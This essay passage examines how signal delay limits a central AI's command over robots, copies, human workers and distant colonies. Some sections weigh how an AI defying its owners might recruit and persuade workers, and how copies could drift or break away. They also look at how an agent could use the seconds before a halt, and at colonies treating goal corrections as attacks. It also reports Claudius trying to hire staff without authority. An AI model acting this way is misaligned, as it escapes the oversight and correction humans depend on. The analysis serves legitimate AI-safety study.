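Many robot designers divide the work this way, using a large model to interpret the scene and the instructions and a smaller, faster one to move the body. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes a clear trend that year toward three layers: slow planning, faster control of movement, and very fast reaction to contact.

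The humanoid robot in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* has three layers of control. The top layer sets goals such as "Carry the bowls to the counter". The middle layer turns camera images and touch into a target position for every joint, and the bottom layer keeps the robot balanced. In a demonstration, the robot spent four minutes unloading and reloading a dishwasher without human help.

The table compares its timing with that of the humanoid in *WB-WAM* (2026), the soccer robot in *HierKick* (2026), and a 2025 Google DeepMind model that The Decoder described. The last row comes from *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which ran 18 open robot models on computers small enough to fit inside a robot.

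| System | What the time measures | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 02, balance | Between commands | 1 ms | Figure |
| Helix 02, joint targets | Between commands | 5 ms | Figure |
| Humanoid, following a planned motion | Between commands | 20 ms | *WB-WAM* |
| Humanoid, making a new plan | Between plans | about 1 s | *WB-WAM* |
| Soccer robot | Whole control loop | about 20 ms | *HierKick* |
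| Gemini Robotics On-Device | From perception to action | 250 ms | The Decoder |
| 18 open models | One call to the model | 77 ms to 6.3 s | Xu and colleagues |

A slow model can keep a robot moving by planning several actions at once. Some of the models Xu and colleagues tested produce 50 actions per call, which is 2.5 seconds of movement at 20 actions a second. The slowest, VLA-0, takes 6.3 seconds to produce eight actions, enough for 0.4 seconds of movement. Before any special tuning, only 10 of the 19 set-ups produced actions as fast as the robot would use them.

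Model size explained little of the difference in speed. VLA-0 is only about a fifth larger than a model that runs 53 times as fast, but it writes out its actions one token at a time. A machine that must act quickly is therefore limited more in how long it can deliberate than in how large a model it can use.

Acting on an old plan can also lead to failure. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Leap-VLA*, tested simulated robots in which a slow model describes the scene and a fast controller acts on the description. A controller whose training matched the slow model's pace succeeded 97.5% of the time. A controller trained on fresh descriptions, but then given a new one only every two seconds, succeeded 61.4% of the time. Success recovered to 95.5% when the controller was trained on old descriptions and given the age of each one. A governor could similarly use the date on the king's letter to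 work out how old his orders were.

### The nearest computer

A computer outside the robot can sometimes make fast decisions for it. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns images and instructions into movements. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) calculated the delay for one widely used VLA on different computers and networks. The right-hand column below shows the results of applying the formula for stale orders to these delays, again assuming a decisive change every twentieth of a second.

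| Where the model runs | Delay | Orders out of date |
|---|---|---|
| On the robot | 53 ms | 65% |
| Nearby server with a data-center chip, over Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms | 15% |
| Distant data center, over a slow cellular link | 273 ms | over 99% |

The calculation assumes ideal software. A real version of the same model on another chip reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) also favors nearby servers, which cut delays by up to about two-thirds. It cites a finding that computing on the robot can reduce the robot's running time per charge by up to about 45%.

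A server in the same factory could be big enough to run an exact copy of the center. The center would then have to delegate to a closer machine, but that machine would run the same model. The server would reach the robot over a local wireless link, though, and even that is too slow for the bottom layer of a robot like Helix 02. By Jiang and colleagues' figures, Wi-Fi 7 adds 2.5 milliseconds each way. If the server sent a balance command every millisecond, each command would arrive based on readings at least five milliseconds old.

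Sending more information also takes longer. Jiang and colleagues considered running the larger part of a model on a server and the part that chooses movements on the robot. The robot would have to download the larger part's internal record of the scene, which would take about 44 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 over 5G. Running everything on the robot would be quicker in most cases. A robot in the middle of a movement may therefore be better off with a short command than with the internal representations that Patel hoped copies would exchange to avoid misunderstandings.

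### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis can decide for themselves but sometimes request permission anyway. The cars do their own driving, and remote staff answer any questions they send. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 such staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. A one-way message between a car and staff typically took 150 milliseconds if the staff were in the United States and 250 milliseconds if they were abroad.

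On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to cross, and waited for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

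According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California regulators, traffic signals began to fail around noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars sat waiting at intersections. The company suspended its service at about 5:55. Waymo reported that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulators' definition of a car needing outside help, although some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of these stops the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car after the others.

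SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. It also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that seems to be the number of stops rather than cars.

Faster links would not have cleared the backlog. Suppose 800 cars are on the road and the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car asks about once an hour, about 13 requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. If each car asks after every ten minutes of driving, the staff can get to it only once every twenty minutes, so it waits ten minutes for each answer. Cutting the message time to zero would save less than a second of that wait. If the cars asked only after every half hour of driving, requests would fall to at most 27 a minute and the backlog would clear.

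Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the cars' requests about dark signals. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context. It also set up an alert for sudden surges in requests so that staff can respond sooner. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems fair, since the cars could cross dark intersections but were following a rule for sending requests that had worked only in smaller outages.

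An AI center could have coped better than Waymo's staff did. Most of the questions were separate tasks, so the center could have started more copies of the AI to answer them. It would have needed spare computing power, because a single event can trigger questions from a whole fleet at once.

However, untangling the traffic required coordinated decisions about the cars. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody might have had to free particular cars first. That may be hard for remote staff who deal with each car separately.

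Some cars may also have been unable to reach anyone because the power cut disrupted cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven companies, found that several often design their cars to pull over if the cars cannot reach remote staff in time. Pulling over to wait is sensible for one car with a broken radio, but much less so when hundreds of cars do it during an earthquake.

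The answer from a remote worker can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of an incident in which a Waymo car relied on wrong information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. Waymo says its cars can reject such advice, but the right to overrule a distant superior helps an agent only if it can tell when the superior is wrong.

### Drones that lose their pilots

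In Ukraine, pilots on both sides steer small explosive drones by radio, and both armies jam the signals. If jamming blocks the signal for the last 500 meters of a flight, a drone traveling at 100 kilometers an hour flies without its pilot's control for 18 seconds. In that time a truck moving at 36 kilometers an hour would cover 180 meters, so a drone that held its last course would miss.

On-board AI can follow the truck instead. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot described a 20-kilometer strike on what appeared to be a tank and said his unit could not have hit it without this guidance.

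A drone's on-board system usually has a limited job. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, listed navigating without GPS, recognizing images, locking on to a target and steering the final approach. The operator still had to do things like identify the target, and generally needed some communication with the drone. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from CSIS, a research center in Washington, also found partial autonomy, with human oversight still critical in decisions to attack. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard called this "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

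Machines seem to be doing a growing share of the work. According to the newsletter Trench Art, AI guidance spread to short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Long-range drones can now navigate by comparing roads and rivers with stored satellite images, according to a ministry account in Euromaidan Press (2026). Near the target, they switch from manual to autonomous control, and their software analyzes video to identify military equipment.

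It is less certain whether any drone in Ukraine has killed people without human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports a claim that this happened in a test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, but treats it as unconfirmed.

A pilot who locks a drone on to a truck delegates very little. The pilot chooses the target while the link works, and the drone makes only the decisions in the last few seconds. An AI center could limit its machines in the same way if it could see the target before losing contact. If it sent a drone to search a jammed area for hours, it would have to delegate the choice of target too. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, so the pilot stays in command until the cable snaps or runs out.

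### What runs on board, and whether it is loyal

A machine in the field often cannot run the center's model, partly because its memory is too slow. A computer normally has to read all of a model's weights to produce each token. The NVIDIA computer in Xu and colleagues' tests can read 273 gigabytes a second, so it would need more than a third of a second per token for a model with 100 gigabytes of weights. One of the data-center chips that Jiang and colleagues considered reads 8,000 gigabytes a second and would need about a hundredth of a second.

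Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that its large "teacher" models are too big to make real-time decisions in a car, so the cars run smaller "student" models trained to imitate them, a method called distillation. A separate system in the car checks each path the student proposes. A center that relied on student models would also have to test their goals separately, because a student that imitates its teacher in training may still act differently in situations the training left out.

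One reply is that a narrow controller has little room to be disloyal. The network that balances Helix 02 has only 10 million weights. It takes in joint positions and body motion and outputs motor commands. It receives no information about who owns the robot or what the robot is for, so it could hardly plan to act against its owner. Engineers can test it for falls much as they would test a car's brakes.

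This is convincing for the lowest layer of control, but a network that cannot betray the center also cannot tell who is sending its commands, so it will balance the robot for anyone who sends them. Even a more capable controller may carry out an order that makes no sense. When Yang and colleagues gave their robots instructions that did not match the scene, the robots went on moving objects anyway, and the researchers had to add a check to stop them. To make its machines notice forged or outdated orders, a center would need to give them more understanding, which would also give them more ways to go wrong.

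More capable models are already starting to run on board. The 18 that Xu and colleagues tested have between 0.45 and 8 billion weights, and some write out their reasoning before they act. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* runs on the robot, for places without a reliable network. Its 2025 predecessor succeeded less often than the cloud version on especially complex reasoning, according to The Decoder. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a model with about 17 billion weights could run on board roughly twice a second. That is too slow to catch a sliding glass but fast enough to decide which room to clean next. A model that can make such choices might also make them to serve goals the center does not share.

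Better on-board computers might eventually run an exact copy of the central model, unless that model grows as fast as the computers improve. But even an exact copy would have less time to think in the field, which could affect whether it obeys. In the simulated investment fund, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually adopted a new goal only when it reasoned at length before acting.

### People who work for an AI

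An AI without enough robots has to rely on people for physical work, as Waymo did when its cars got stuck during the power cut. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, and emergency crews moved at least two of them. City officials objected that these crews should be dealing with emergencies. The people an AI needs may already have another employer and more urgent duties.

An AI that relies on human workers again faces the problems of hidden information and hidden action. Suppose it hires a technician to install a pump in a remote building. The technician knows whether the bolts are tight and whether the old pump needed replacing, while the AI knows only what its sensors and the technician report. The AI cannot load a fresh copy of the technician, inspect their thoughts or run them through a thousand simulated jobs.

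Detailed public records of AI systems directing people are scarce, but Anthropic's office shop is one small case. Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, needed people to deliver goods, stock the shelves and approve purchases. When an employee said that several people had taken things without paying, Claudius first proposed messaging them to demand payment, although it could not identify them. It then asked the employee who reported the thefts to become its security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. If the plan had gone ahead, Claudius would have depended on one employee both to report thefts and to prevent them, much as the Hudson's Bay Committee had relied on Humphrey Marten.

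The staff were testing Claudius partly for fun. A newer model might have known the minimum wage and asked for a camera, but it would still have depended on somebody to install it.

### Watching, paying and persuading workers

An AI would probably improve most on the Hudson's Bay Company by monitoring workers constantly. It could assign a copy of itself to watch each worker's camera all day, without hiring inspectors who might steal too. Suppose a worker could sell a stolen part for $500. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the worker must stand to lose at least $9,500 to make the theft not worthwhile, but if the chance is 50%, $500 is enough. An AI that caught more thieves could therefore rely less on bonds and high wages.

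Cameras do not reveal every fault, however. A worker can make a bad weld in full view, and no one may notice until the pipe bursts. The AI could test the weld, or send a second worker who does not know the first to inspect it. Two people would probably be less likely to make the same mistake than two copies of one model, so human checkers have an advantage here.

Payment requires money and some way to enforce a bargain. Anthropic did not let Claudius make payments without a person's approval. An AI that ran a company with its owners' consent could hire people in the ordinary way and take them to court if they stole, but one that was defying its owners could not safely go to court, and its workers could threaten to expose it. Wages might not stop those workers from betraying it either. A Hudson's Bay servant who hid furs wanted money, but a technician who thought the AI was dangerous might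 give up a good salary to help shut it down.

An AI might persuade such a person, since it could talk to each worker every day and adapt its arguments to what that worker cared about. In Anthropic's shop, though, employees often talked Claudius into bad deals, and reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* also found ways to get things free when Anthropic let them try the shop. An AI that was better at persuading and harder to persuade would do better, but it would need workers to stay loyal for months, not just agree during a conversation, including when they were alone with the pump and when friends, rivals or the police were arguing against it.

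How long an AI would need people depends partly on how quickly robots improve. Helix 02 performed 61 separate actions in its four minutes with the dishwasher, but it did so in a kitchen, not on a building site or in a mine. If a robot replaced a technician, the AI could test the robot's goals before sending it out and reset it afterwards. However, the AI would still depend on people until robots could also build and repair robots.

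## The speed of light and minds that think fast

Better robots and faster chips could remove many delays in commanding machines, but they cannot make signals travel faster than light. Light covers about 300,000 kilometers a second in empty space and about 200,000 in glass fiber. The far side of the Earth is 20,000 kilometers away along the surface, so a question sent by cable and its answer take at least a fifth of a second, even if working out the answer takes no time.

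Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, argues that communication has essentially reached its physical limit while computing has not. Current computers switch about 100,000 times more slowly than ordinary matter would allow. If AI systems keep getting faster and the links between them do not, each message will take longer relative to the thinking at either end.

### Delay in the mind's own time

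One way to measure this is to multiply the physical delay, *T*, by the speed-up factor, *k*, which is how many times faster than a human the mind thinks. The result, *kT*, is how long a human would need to do the thinking that the mind could do while it waits. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes Bostrom's estimate that a brain emulation running a million times faster than a person could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. For such a mind, a delay of a fifth of a second is equivalent to 2.3 days of human thinking time. The speed-up would have to be about 80 million for the same delay to match a six-month exchange of letters.

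Current models are much slower than these speeds. A person speaks two or three words a second. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 37 words, so it is roughly 15 times as fast. Some specialized chips run models at a few thousand tokens a second, or around a thousand times the speed of speech. Words are only a rough measure of thought, since a model may need more or fewer of them than a person to reach the same conclusion.

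| Exchange between | Shortest possible time | At 15 times human speed | At a million times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite sides of the Earth, by cable | 0.2 seconds | 3 seconds | 2.3 days |
| Earth and the Moon | 2.6 seconds | 38 seconds | 30 days |
| Earth and Mars, at the average distance | 25 minutes | 6 hours | 48 years |
| Earth and the nearest star beyond the Sun | 8.5 years | 127 years | 8.5 million years |

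A million-fold speed-up would be very hard to reach with today's designs. The model would have to write about 3.3 million tokens a second, or one every 0.3 millionths of a second. Large models compute each token by passing numbers through a series of layers, often around a hundred, and each layer needs the output of the one before. That allows about three billionths of a second per layer, in which light travels less than a meter, so the hardware for one copy would have to be extremely compact.

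Extreme speed would also be expensive. In *Henson On Ems*, a blog post about fast brain emulations, Robin Hanson argues that running a million times faster should cost a million times more, which many minds could not afford. For the same money, a center could run a million copies at ordinary speed, which would do just as well for work that divides into separate tasks. Extreme speed would be worth paying for mainly when each step of thinking depends on the last, or when a rival was thinking just as fast.

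### Whether fast minds would split into separate cultures

Cannell (2011), in *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, argues that very fast minds would drift apart much as scattered human groups did. Cannell compares message delays with the time a brain cell takes to fire, roughly one-thousandth of a second. When news took months to cross a continent, the delay was more than a billion times longer. Groups developed new ideas and habits faster than these could spread, so languages and cultures split. Today a message crosses the world in a few tenths of a second, and cultures seem to be converging.

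A million-fold speed-up would return the ratio to about its level before the telegraph. At a billion-fold, an exchange across the Earth would take more than six years of thinking time. Cannell concludes that whole civilizations would then play out their histories in what humans would experience as moments, and that a global government or a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a single authority in charge of the world, would be unlikely or impossible. That conclusion about world authority assumes the billion-fold speed-up, which is a thousand times further from present technology than the million-fold speed-up behind the figure of 2.3 days.

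If the copies thought faster, the links would also carry less data per hour of the copies' own time. The hourly reports from 10,000 copies in the earlier example took about a tenth of a megabit per second. If each copy thought a million times faster and reported after every hour of its own time, the reports would need 100 gigabits per second. A modern undersea cable could carry that, but it might not be able to carry the copies' complete records.

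Fast minds could respond by moving closer together. Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that those who need to talk often might live on computers in the same building. *Superintelligence 5* lists another of his suggestions, that a fast mind might cope with a slow world by being tiny or living in a virtual world.

The engineer Keith Henson works out how small such a community would be in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*. Suppose conversation becomes awkward once a reply takes more than two seconds of a mind's own time. The greatest distance between two speakers is then

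*d* = *ct*/(2*k*),

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the two seconds. For a speed-up of a million, *d* is 300 meters. Henson imagines about 28 million minds, each in a ten-centimeter cube, covering a sphere 300 meters across in the deep ocean, where cold water would carry off the heat. Each tenfold increase in speed makes the sphere ten times narrower and cuts its population to a hundredth.

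If all the center's copies could run in one such sphere, the center would have no distant provinces to command. But some copies would have to be near the mines, power stations and robots, which would still be spread over the planet.

Hanson doubts that the distance over which people can easily converse determines the size of a society. People maintained integrated cultures when messages took weeks, and many separate cultures survive even though people can now phone each other across the world. City sizes have depended more on how far people can commute in an hour. Hanson accepts that fast minds might have some unit of organization within easy talking distance, but expects them to have important dealings on larger scales too. Spain's long rule over the Philippines fits this view, although the connection between them was loose.

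How far copies of an AI diverge would depend on how much they change between messages. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second produces about ten while it waits for an answer from the far side of the world. At a million times the speed of speech, it would produce about 670,000 tokens in the same wait, several times the length of the simulated investment-fund runs in which every model drifted to some extent. The center could not supervise such a copy from across an ocean, but it could keep tested copies at every site to check and reset the others. Those local supervisors would have to judge for themselves what counted as drift.

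### How much changes during the wait

Commenters on Cannell's post replied that a long wait need not trouble an AI, because it could slow itself down until the delay seemed short. A commenter on Henson's article added that a fast mind could run a thousand times as many projects at once, just as Magellan's backers did not sit idle for the three years before his ship returned.

These replies deal with boredom, but an order can still go out of date while the center waits patiently. The formula for stale orders, 1 − e^(−*rT*), uses physical time and does not include the speed-up factor. If the decisive changes are storms, harvests or worn-out engines, they come at the same rate, *r*, however fast anyone thinks, and a delay of a fifth of a second is harmless.

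For events like these, thinking faster helps the center, because the command delay includes the time it takes to decide. A mind that thought a thousand times faster than a person could make an hour-long decision in 3.6 seconds, or 3.8 including the signal's round trip. Sandberg notes that a missile needs only about five minutes to fly between Islamabad and Delhi, which leaves leaders hardly any time to talk. A center that thought a thousand times faster could fit three and a half days of deliberation into those five minutes. An exchange with the other side of the world would take up just over three minutes of those three and a half days.

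The result changes when the decisive events are the moves of rivals who have sped up as well. If a rival at human speed makes such moves at a rate *r*₀, one that is *k* times faster makes them at a rate *kr*₀. The exponent *rT* then becomes

*kr*₀*T* = *r*₀ × (*kT*),

and *kT* is the delay in the mind's own time. In this case Cannell's measure is the right one. The table assumes a cable exchange across the Earth and one decisive change a day at human speed.

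| Speed-up factor | Delay in the mind's own time | Orders out of date, physical events | Orders out of date, equally fast rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 seconds | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |
| 1,000 | 3.3 minutes | 0.0002% | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 0.0002% | 21% |
| 1 million | 2.3 days | 0.0002% | 90% |

Most real contests would fall between the last two columns. A fast mind might plan an attack in a second, but its ships and robots would need hours to carry it out. Sandberg points out that machinery responds slowly, and that very fast sensors collect so little light or sound in each instant that noise drowns out the signal. Rivals could therefore act as fast as they think only inside computers, for example by hacking, trading or bargaining with other AIs.

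Events inside computers can also speed up without any single mind thinking faster. If 10,000 copies work on one large program and each changes it once an hour, the program changes almost three times a second. If any of those changes could make an order wrong, a delay of a fifth of a second would leave 43% of the orders out of date. A center could avoid this by dividing the program so that most changes affected only a few copies, but that again means leaving more decisions to the copies.

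Sandberg also applies this reasoning to rebellion. An empire cannot hold a province that can dig in before soldiers arrive from the capital. If thinking gets faster and communication does not, the province can prepare sooner and has more reason to break away from a capital that slows it down. For instance, OpenAI's system for halting its agents takes up to 35 seconds. An agent running at 15 times human speed could do about nine minutes of human thinking in that time, and at a million times, more than a year's worth. But the agent would still depend on electricity, and planning would not help it if every route off its machine was closed.

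### Trading by computer

Fast programs already compete with each other in financial markets. According to Sandberg, trading delays fell from seconds around 2000 to milliseconds by 2010, too short for any human trader to match. By one estimate, a one-millisecond lead was worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars.

Trading firms responded by moving their computers. Henson quotes a talk in which the technologist Kevin Slavin describes firms hollowing out buildings in Lower Manhattan to be near the point where internet cables enter the city. Slavin says firms on Wall Street were eight microseconds behind, which is the time a signal in fiber takes to travel about 1.6 kilometers.

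Suppose a head office in London wanted to approve every trade its program made in New York. The cities are about 5,600 kilometers apart, so a message and its reply would take at least 56 milliseconds to make the round trip by fiber. If prices changed enough to alter the decision every ten milliseconds on average, more than 99% of the approvals would be out of date when they arrived. If a computer one kilometer from the stock exchange gave the approvals instead, 0.1% would be out of date.

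The program near the exchange therefore has to choose its own trades. The firm in London can still pick the strategy, cap the losses and shut the program down. This arrangement looks more like Hanson's picture than Cannell's, because the trading programs have not broken away from their firms. They are much simpler than copies of a general AI would be, and have no evident wish to leave.

Deciding quickly on the spot has its own dangers. In 2013 oil prices jumped after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War, fought forty years earlier. Checking the news first would have taken too long, and Sandberg argues that once prices were moving, it no longer made sense to act only on the truth. A center whose copies had to react this fast would have to accept some similar mistakes.

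Exchanges limit the damage with circuit breakers, rules that automatically stop trading in certain conditions. A center could give its distant copies similar limits, which would act without waiting for a message. But Sandberg warns that circuit breakers respond only to events their designers described in advance and may give a false sense of security about everything else.

### Driving on Mars

Mars is between about 55 million and 400 million kilometers from Earth, so a signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes each way. Because of this delay, human planners choose a rover's waypoints, usually no more than 100 meters apart, and send the whole route at once instead of steering in real time.

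On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 meters along routes that Anthropic's Claude had planned. According to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (JPL, 2026), these were the first drives on another world that an AI had planned. Engineers at JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the rover, gave Claude orbital images and slope maps, and Claude marked out a path around boulders and sand ripples.

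Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that Claude built the path from ten-meter segments, then criticized and revised its own work. The engineers tested the commands in a simulation that modeled more than 500,000 variables, and made only minor changes. Ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples in one narrow corridor more clearly, so the engineers divided the route there more finely. They estimated that using Claude this way would halve route-planning time.

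Claude worked on Earth, so it sped up the planning but not the signal, which took about 20 minutes each way. The rover still had to find its own way between waypoints. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the paths the rover's software evaluated from moment to moment during the second drive, which took two and a half hours. If the rover had stopped every ten meters to wait for instructions from Earth, the drive would have taken another 16 hours.

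The Mars rover Perseverance has covered more than 90% of its total distance using self-driving software to evaluate the terrain, compared with about 5% for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) gives this software much of the credit for the rover's passing 45 kilometers in five and a half years, a distance that took Opportunity almost 15 years.

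Perseverance also manages part of its own timetable. Until October 2023, staff on Earth fixed the start times of its activities in advance. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes how a program on the rover has since adjusted the schedule to suit conditions on Mars and the time each task actually takes. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's* (2026) puts the gain in scientific productivity at more than 10%. Letting the rover decide improved its work even though it had no rivals.

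Mars is in one respect easy to manage from a distance, because its boulders hardly move. A route based on last month's pictures is usually still good, while the rover's progress and the time its tasks take can change within minutes. The center can therefore choose the destination and leave the steering to the rover. A settlement on Mars would have more urgent problems, such as a fire or a burst tank. When the planets were farthest apart, instructions from Earth could not arrive until 44 minutes after the emergency began, so the copies there would need enough skill and authority to deal with it themselves.

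### Orders between the stars

The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light-years away, so a question and its answer would take about eight and a half years, compared with three to five years for Spain's exchanges with Manila. Spain could send soldiers about as fast as it sent letters, but a starship would travel more slowly than a radio signal. If a colony ten light-years away rebelled and the center's ships flew at a tenth of the speed of light, the news would take ten years to reach the center and the ships another hundred to arrive, giving the rebels 110 years to prepare.

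Cannell doubts that fast minds would go to the stars, because they could grow more quickly by improving their computers at home. A commenter on the post answered that those improvements would eventually run out, and that whoever had already claimed other stars would then have far more resources than those who had stayed behind.

In their Forethought essay on keeping an institution's goals fixed, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend interpreting complex goals centrally, but only as far as the speed of light allows. An institution that aimed only to outlive the Earth could settle a few neighboring solar systems, and its interpreters there could consult each other within years. If it instead spread across many galaxies, its most distant parts could not communicate at all.

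They think separated colonies could still follow the original goals, provided each expedition set out with stable values. Error correction would help preserve the stored description of those goals. Suppose random damage corrupts one number in a thousand. If a colony keeps five copies of the file and takes the majority value for each number, only about one in a hundred million will be wrong. But a perfect file would not stop a working AI from drifting, so each colony would need its own supervisors and interpreters.

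A flaw in the original goals would be very hard to fix after the ships had left. The center's correction would arrive years later, and a colony designed to resist any change to its goals might treat the message as an attack. The essay also cites a 1998 paper in which Hanson describes colonies that vary and compete. Among such colonies, one that came to care more about expansion than about its instructions might claim more stars than its loyal neighbors did, long before the center heard about it.

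Two colonies that met after a long separation might have developed different ways of pursuing the same goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest giving every expedition, before it leaves, the same procedure for settling such differences. Neither colony could appeal to the center in time, so the procedure would work only if both were still willing to follow it.
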